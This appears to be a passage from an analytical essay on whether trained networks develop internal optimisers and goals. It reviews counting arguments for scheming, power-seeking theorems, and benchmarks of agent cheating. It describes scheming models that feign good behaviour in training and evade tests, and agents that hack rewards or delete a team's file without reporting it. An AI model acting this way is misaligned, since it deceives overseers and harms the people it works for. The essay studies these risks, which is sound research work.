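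Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, which speeds up learning. For a five-layer network, they had to tune the learning rate and the transformation separately for each step. The match was then almost perfect, but it is weaker evidence than the single-layer result because they adjusted the variant to fit networks they had already trained. The match was worse with standard softmax attention.

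Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, constructed transformer weights that carry out two procedures, gradient descent and a method that calculates the best fit directly. They then trained standard transformers and checked which known procedure best matched the transformers' predictions. The most informative cases had too few examples to determine the answer. Suppose y is a weighted sum of two inputs, and the only example has both inputs equal to 1 and y = 2. Weights of 2 and 0 fit this example, as do 0 and 2, and 1 and 1. If the next question has inputs 1 and 0, these three pairs of weights give 2, 0 and 1. The usual least-squares method picks the smallest weights that fit, 1 and 1, so it predicts 1. A 16-layer transformer reliably made the least-squares prediction in such cases.

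The algorithm that best described the transformers' behaviour changed with their depth. One-layer transformers behaved most like a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which allows some error in exchange for smaller weights, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the large transformer behaved like ridge regression with the optimal setting for that amount of noise.

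However, we can't tell from its predictions alone how the 16-layer transformer works. Gradient descent that starts from zero also reaches the smallest weights that fit, if it takes enough steps. Akyürek and colleagues compared the transformer only with gradient descent that took a single step or made a single pass through the examples. They could read the fitted weights from the transformer's later layers, but the weights were stored in a more complicated form than in their constructions.

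These networks are optimisers only in a limited sense. The hand-written layer reduces squared error, and von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers. But the layer calculates only which way to move, without calculating the loss or comparing candidate lines, so it arguably lacks the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. The loss it reduces is also very close to the training loss and concerns only the numbers in the prompt.

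### Do ordinary language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights of ordinary language models do this for any task. The constructions prove the first. The experiments above do not test the second, because they used transformers trained specifically on prompts full of regression examples, while language models learn from ordinary text.

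Shen and colleagues tested predictions of the constructions in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. In a network of that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the hand-written matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's matrices contained far fewer values close to zero. Under the constructions, the order of the examples also should not matter, because the attention layer adds up their contributions. When the researchers gave LLaMA eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its answers varied much more than those of copies trained on the same examples by gradient descent.

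Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next words according to each version of the model. The lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders matched each other more closely than either matched the list from a copy trained on those examples. Training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on the news task, and training on 512 raised it to 69%, roughly what LLaMA achieved with far fewer examples in its prompt. They suggest that the prompt may help the model recognise a task it has already learned.

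These results refute the general claim that in-context learning works like training the whole model. They are weaker evidence against a small gradient-descent procedure hidden inside the model. LLaMA processes text from left to right, so its processing of an early example can't use later ones, and a multi-layer version of the procedure would also depend on the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the places in the network where the procedure might be, and they acknowledge that checking them all was infeasible.

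More recent work suggests that training often produces a variant of the expected procedure. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a single layer learns to sort examples into two classes by performing a rescaled version of gradient descent. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that the predictions of transformers trained to fit curves get closer to those of an exact method from layer to layer, as we would expect from a procedure that improves its answer step by step.

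The procedure a network learns also depends on how varied its training is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes two kinds of predictor. A memorising predictor fits the current examples using only tasks from training, while a generalising predictor can use any task of the same type. Suppose the only training tasks were the lines y = x and y = 5x. Given the two examples above, a memorising predictor would answer about 3, because y = x fits them better than y = 5x. A generalising predictor would answer 6. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which training on 10 tasks made performance on new tasks worse over time, whereas training on 100 steadily improved it. The direction of this effect matches Hubinger and colleagues' argument about variety, although a generalising predictor doesn't have to search for anything.

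### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that, to play chess well by itself, a network would plausibly have to learn something like a search through possible moves. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. The network alone chooses each move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

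The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate internal activity for each square, so the researchers could replace the activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position. On average, doing this at the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among nearly all the other squares, even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle would have lowered it only to about 37%.

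The researchers also found a place where information seems to travel from the later move to the earlier one. When they set one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control attention in the network to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could read White's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

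This shows that the network uses information about future moves, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and can look up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. Training also favoured such behaviour, because the network learned to imitate choices made with the help of an external search program.

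Look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not its final choice. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers tended to favour safe, quiet moves over sacrifices. When the researchers counteracted this tendency, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

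The same network also has an output that estimates who will win. The researchers used it to compare the positions after the correct move and after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave the correct move a better chance of winning. The network contains both look-ahead and something like an objective, but it doesn't reliably choose the move that scores best. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism and the estimate of winning chances would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the correct move in these positions.

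### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how the game works. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

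For each square, the researchers trained a probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced a short route with a longer one when the short one was blocked. The researchers could steer the agent's behaviour by altering the plans inside the network.

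In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in an agent of the same design. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them record where the agent or a box will go. The researchers erased what different groups of channels had stored from the previous step.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
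|---|---|
| All 59 that record routes | 57.6% |
| 37 of these, picked at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

By changing the recorded route of a box, they could make the agent take a different action of their choice 86.3% of the time.

They also identified the weights that build the routes. Some extend a route by one square in the same direction, and others make it turn. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can take over. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

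This is good evidence of search, since the agent builds possible routes and abandons those that fail. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Some channels mark the targets, and routes grow from them, but the route with the strongest activity wins, which can happen without any part of the network scoring the complete plan. So the agent clearly plans, but it may meet only part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. There is also some evidence of limited planning in a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planning over a single line of text.

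### From a construction to a test

The hand-written weights were useful even though they couldn't show what training would produce. Von Oswald and colleagues used them to work out which matrices to look for and how a trained layer should fail on unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues used them to find consequences they could check, such as the share of zeros and the effect of reordering the examples. A vaguer claim that language models optimise something internally would have been much harder to test.

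A failed match rules out only the construction tested. The deeper transformers didn't follow plain gradient descent, but followed a close variant of it. So LLaMA's lack of zeros is good evidence that it doesn't contain those particular matrices, but only weak evidence that it contains no optimiser at all.

For Sokoban, the description came from studying the trained network, but it served the same purpose. If certain weights extend the routes, strengthening them should help the agent maintain longer plans. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, and an agent trained only on boards 10 squares across then solved a puzzle on a board 40 squares across.

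A similar experiment could test for an objective. Researchers could change only the activity that marks the targets, leave the picture of the board as it is, and see whether the agent makes competent plans to push boxes to the new places. If it did, they would have found something editable inside the network that works like a goal. They would still have to explain why training produced that goal rather than one of the many others that fit the same rewards.

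## Arguments from how many goals would fit

An agent that has learned to push boxes onto targets could have learned many other goals that would have earned it the same rewards. Some people argue from this that when many goals fit an AI system's training and its developers intended only one, the system will probably end up with one of the others. This claim is stronger than the claim that some bad goal fits the training, because it implies that most of the goals that fit are bad. Whether most of them are bad depends on what one counts, and training doesn't necessarily reach the most numerous kind of goal most often.

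### Why schemers seem to outnumber other models

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this reasoning to scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Suppose a model wants as many lighthouses as possible to exist in fifty years. If it understands that it is in training, and that its developers will change it if it performs badly, its best plan for now is to earn high reward and wait. A model that wants as many violins as possible has the same reason to behave well. Neither goal has anything to do with the task, so a great many other long-term goals would work too. A model that isn't a schemer needs a much more specific goal to earn high reward.

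In the "strict" counting argument, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a weaker, "hazy" version more convincing. In this version, training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it.

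Both versions assume that the model has goals and understands its situation, that many goals would make scheming worthwhile, and that schemers would do almost as well in training as any model could. Carlsmith asks why we would expect a non-schemer if we grant all this.

Carlsmith thinks two other arguments for expecting schemers also depend on counting, since both rely on the large number of goals that would lead to scheming. The first is that training may happen to land on an ambitious long-term goal. The second is that schemers can have simpler goals than other models, and training favors simple solutions.

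### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. A network that generalises has to do something fairly specific on new examples, whereas one that overfits, fitting only its training examples, can do almost anything on new ones. There are therefore more possible networks that overfit, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

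They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems (counting numbers with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible answers. A function that fits the examples can give any of these answers to each of the remaining 99,999,008 problems, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit, a number with about 430 million digits. Only one of them is addition, and the share that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems. If counting functions were a reliable guide, larger networks would also generalise worse, because they can express more functions, but they usually generalise better.

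The experiment with random labels is evidence that networks can represent the bad functions. So is a later experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new examples. Many had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training passed near many solutions with less than 53% accuracy on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, but still reached 98.5%.

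This refutes the step from "most functions that fit are bad" to "training will probably find a bad one". Belrose and Pope think it also refutes the hazy argument, since a network could overfit in many ways too, but that is less clear. Before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously, and a standard textbook from 2006 illustrated the risk with polynomials like the gardener's. Evidence about trained networks later settled the matter, and there is much less evidence of that kind about scheming.

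### What to count

Both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some of them. It works for dice because manufacturers make them to land on each side equally often. In other cases, the probabilities can depend on how one describes the possibilities.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

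- If we pick the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all its possibilities as equally likely. Without knowing how someone will draw the line, we can't say which answer is right. Similarly, we could count an AI system's possible goals by their descriptions in English, by the computer programs that specify them, or by the weights that produce them.

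For a trained network, counting settings of the weights is a better starting point than counting descriptions of goals, because training changes the weights. Suppose ten goals fit the training data, one good and nine bad. If 810 settings produce the good goal and 10 produce each bad one, then 90 of the 900 settings produce a bad goal. Counting settings therefore puts the chance of a bad goal at 10%, whereas counting goals puts it at 90%.

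Training may also reach some settings more easily than others. If it is r times as likely to reach any given bad setting as any given good one, the chance of a bad goal is 90r/(810 + 90r), which simplifies to r/(9 + r).

| r | Chance of a bad goal |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 90% |

Training would have to make each bad setting 81 times as likely as each good one to produce the 90% that came from counting goals. But the good goal's 810 settings are only an assumption. If it had nine settings instead, and the bad goals had the other 891, the chance of a bad goal would be 99% even if training favoured no setting over another (r = 1). The number of goals doesn't determine how many settings each one has or how training chooses among them.

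In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument that takes such weights into account. One commenter explained that counting and simplicity are then closely linked. Suppose a string of 20 bits specifies a system's goal. If a goal needs only the first five bits, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings produce it. A goal that needs 12 bits leaves eight free, so only 256 strings produce it. The simple goal therefore gets 128 times the weight of the complicated one. The corrected argument doesn't imply that networks will fail to learn addition, because far more settings can produce a short rule like addition than a table of arbitrary answers.

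The commenter thought that the corrected argument still predicts bad goals. A specification might amount to the instruction "pursue whatever goal the leftover bits describe". Such a specification is short, so many settings fit it, and nearly all the resulting goals would be unintended. Another commenter asked what counting contributes once we weigh goals by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 60%.

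A defender of the argument answered that, under every reasonable weighting they had tried, bad generalisations still far outweighed good ones. That might be true, but this claim about weightings needs its own support and has to be compatible with the fact that networks learn to recognise pictures and follow instructions. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes a similar point about biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. It doesn't follow that intelligent animals rarely have legs, because natural selection doesn't pick sequences at random. The paper still treats counting as some evidence, but as weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train systems.

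Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training would select for it. One measure is program length, but a short program can take a very long time to run, and a network has only a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. Deception may take extra computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both what is true and what it is pretending.

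### Measuring how much room a solution has

Mingard and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, tested whether training favours solutions that occupy a larger volume, meaning a larger share of the possible weights. For small image and text tasks, they compared the probability that training ends at a particular function with the probability that random weights that fit the training data compute that function. They identified each function by the labels it gives to a set of test examples. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and both were higher for functions that made few mistakes on the test examples. In terms of the toy example, this suggests that r is often not far from 1.

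In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues removed gradient descent. One of their methods repeatedly picks random weights until a network gets every training example right. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. The method becomes impractical with more data. If a random network has an even chance of getting each two-way label right, about one in 1,000 will fit ten labels, but only about one in 10³⁰ will fit 100.

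Later work gives the volume explanation mixed support. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also compared random networks with trained ones on small datasets. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, and they attribute this to gradient descent rather than to volume. Deeper networks generalised worse by either method, which they attribute to the architecture. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to estimate the volume around a trained network. They found that networks that fit their training data but generalise badly occupy smaller volumes, as the volume explanation predicts.

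These results explain why networks can learn addition even though other functions vastly outnumber it, but they are weaker evidence about goals. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, two networks count as computing the same function if they give the same labels to the test examples. A schemer and an honest model that behave identically on those examples would therefore count as one function, and the experiments would measure a single volume for both. To apply the result to scheming, someone would have to measure how that volume divides between them.

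### Is a schemer like an overfitted network?

An overfitted network does badly on new examples of the same kind as its training data. A schemer would do well on them, because it would give the right answers for as long as it expected to benefit from doing so. Networks' success on new examples is therefore good evidence against overfitting but hardly any evidence against scheming. This weakens Belrose and Pope's comparison, but it doesn't repair the strict argument, which still needs a reason to think that training treats all the goals alike.

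The difference matters only if the model can scheme. The commenter who equated counting with simplicity noted that an agent in a simple video game can't, and agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is unlikely for other reasons. But they thought that anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the rarity of those abilities among random networks is no longer evidence against scheming.

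Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a goal that we could pick from a list. Carlsmith describes a way of thinking about models as having a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in it. If models worked like that, it might make sense to ask which of the many possible goals would end up in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a model. An engine that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present task, so a more specialised system would usually be more efficient.

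Belrose and Pope compare the argument with a puzzle about frogs. A frog that aims at small black dots will catch as many flies as one that aims at flies, provided that most black dots nearby are flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that this is a problem for natural selection, because it can't select for one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that it doesn't have to, because a frog that catches flies wherever it is likely to live has the right aim in every sense that matters. This is a good answer for frogs in a pond, but if someone moves the frog to a room where the black dots are lead shot, the difference can kill it. The worry about scheming concerns situations that differ from training in this way.

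Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting doesn't support such a low figure, since a flaw in an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They also argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But the earlier example of the assistant that misbehaves only when 16 particular bits are all ones showed that such a bias needn't rule out a rare and sudden change.

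### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

People also use counting arguments to predict what an AI system will do when they don't know its goal. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known results of this type in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

A robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, someone switches it off. If it goes right, it can then choose to end up in the kitchen, the office or the storeroom. Its reward depends only on which of these four outcomes it reaches.

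- Left: off
- Right: kitchen, office or storeroom

Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in six of these, so going left is optimal in those six and going right is optimal in the other 18. The split is the same for any four different numbers, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the reward functions, although none of them has to be defined in terms of survival or freedom.

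In the theorems, an option is optimal for "most" reward functions if, roughly, it is optimal for at least half of the variants produced by swapping a reward function's rewards between outcomes. If the right-hand side contains a copy of everything available on the left, with the outcomes relabelled, at least half of the variants favour the right. Turner and colleagues also define power as, roughly, the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward an agent can get from a given position. If each outcome's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, this average is 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right.

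The theorem is correct, but "most reward functions" are not the ones that developers are most likely to use. Developers who want the robot to switch off when it reaches the junction will give that outcome the highest reward. This choice gives them one of the six reward functions that favour going left, and the other 18 no longer matter. To predict power-seeking from the theorem, one must also assume that the robot's goal will behave like a random draw, at least for the choice at the junction. The counting argument for scheming lacked the same premise.

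The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose a robot that goes left can choose whether someone switches it off by button, by lever or by unplugging it. If we treat these as three outcomes, each direction leads to three outcomes, and half of the reward functions favour each direction. Whether the robot tends to avoid shutdown then depends on whether its reward function can assign different rewards to shutdown by button and shutdown by lever. As with the coherence theorems, we have to decide which differences matter before we can apply the mathematics.

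Finally, the theorem describes optimal policies, and training may not find one. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot never learned to press the button that would have earned it the most reward. Turner later regretted the paper's influence and said he sometimes fantasised about retracting it, because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies help predict what reinforcement learning produces.

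### Systems that can be pointed at different targets

Turner still endorses a more general result from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), which replaces optimality with retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

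Suppose the robot at the junction is satisfied with any outcome worth at least 3, and picks at random among those. In 12 of the 24 cases, being off is worth 3 or 4, which leaves one satisfactory outcome on each side, so the robot goes left half the time. In the other 12 cases it always goes right. Averaged over all 24, it goes right 75% of the time, as often as the optimal robot, although it doesn't try to get the highest reward. But a robot that always turns left because of a broken wheel isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

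This makes the argument more relevant to training, which can be retargetable even if it never finds an optimal policy. Developers use training because changing the reward changes what the system does. But the result still concerns most settings of a procedure, and developers choose settings for a purpose. The result shows that they may have to choose carefully to get the robot to accept being switched off, but not that they will fail.

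### Power when the goal is unknown

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) asks how much can be proved with weaker assumptions. The earlier theorems mostly concern agents that maximise a sum of rewards over time, or environments with particular rules. Tarsney considers any finite decision tree and any utility function over its final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random, subject only to three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, no range of utility functions is impossible, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

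In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first option. If that option extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent gets whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options as well.

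An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose being off is worth 0.5 to the robot and the best room is worth 0.8, but to reach the rooms it must pass a stairwell where it could fall, an outcome worth 0. The robot should go right if the chance of a fall is below 37.5%, because at that chance the expected value of going right is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as being off.

In many real choices, however, each option rules out something that the other allows, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can pick one of two powers:

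- Veto: it rules out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely.
- Boost: it raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose one of two powers. The veto rules out its worst outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost gives its best outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. If the agent is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the rest, its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost. If it is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the rest, its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. So we need to know which kinds of goals are common before we can say which power a random agent would probably choose.

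Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents pursue power by default has some truth, but may be of little use for prediction when pursuing power is risky or rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can get almost whatever it wants. Even this kind of power needn't harm anyone. If four friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

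Two other philosophers had been more sceptical. Tarsney reports that Gallow (2024) considered it uninteresting to define power as the ability to achieve one's ends and then prove that it is useful, and that Thorstad (2024) found little support for fears of catastrophe in the earlier theorems. Tarsney's results partly answer Gallow, because Tarsney doesn't define power in terms of the agent's own goals. But Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and allows that developers might reliably produce systems with no inclination to seek power.

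### What training has found

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes the experiment in which an agent playing a game called CoinRun learned to go right instead of going to the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully after the researchers moved the coin, so the failure was not a general loss of ability.

As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out, the researchers could fix the problem by placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of training episodes. An astronomical number of strange rules would have fitted those episodes too, but the agent learned to go for the coin. Counting the goals that fit the training data doesn't predict either result. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a simple rival to the intended goal when the training data don't separate the two, and that a few informative examples can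 be enough to prevent this. It doesn't show how often this happens in other systems, and it isn't an example of scheming, because the agent was not aware that it was in training.

Current language models provide a different kind of evidence. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat when carrying out ordinary tasks as agents. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a model had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

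| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, far too large a difference to be measurement error. All these models could in principle have learned to cheat or not to cheat, so counting possible behaviours gives no reason to expect such different rates. The differences must come from how developers built and trained the models, though the scores alone can't show which parts of that process mattered.

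A cheating rate doesn't directly measure a goal, because it can change a great deal while the model's weights stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no record of teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was also empty.

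In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity challenges and found that increasingly strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though a warning increased it for four of the models. Some of these changes could come from a fixed desire to pass the tests, if a model cheats only when it expects to get away with it, or from a habit of copying whatever seems normal in the situation. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the chance of getting caught separately from what the other agents do.

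The scores are least informative about schemers. When a model cheats openly in more than half of its runs, its developers can see the cheating and try to correct it, but Carlsmith's schemer would avoid cheating whenever it suspected a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is good evidence that a current model can complete these tasks with almost no cheating, but a schemer that recognised the scenarios as tests could achieve the same score as an honest model.
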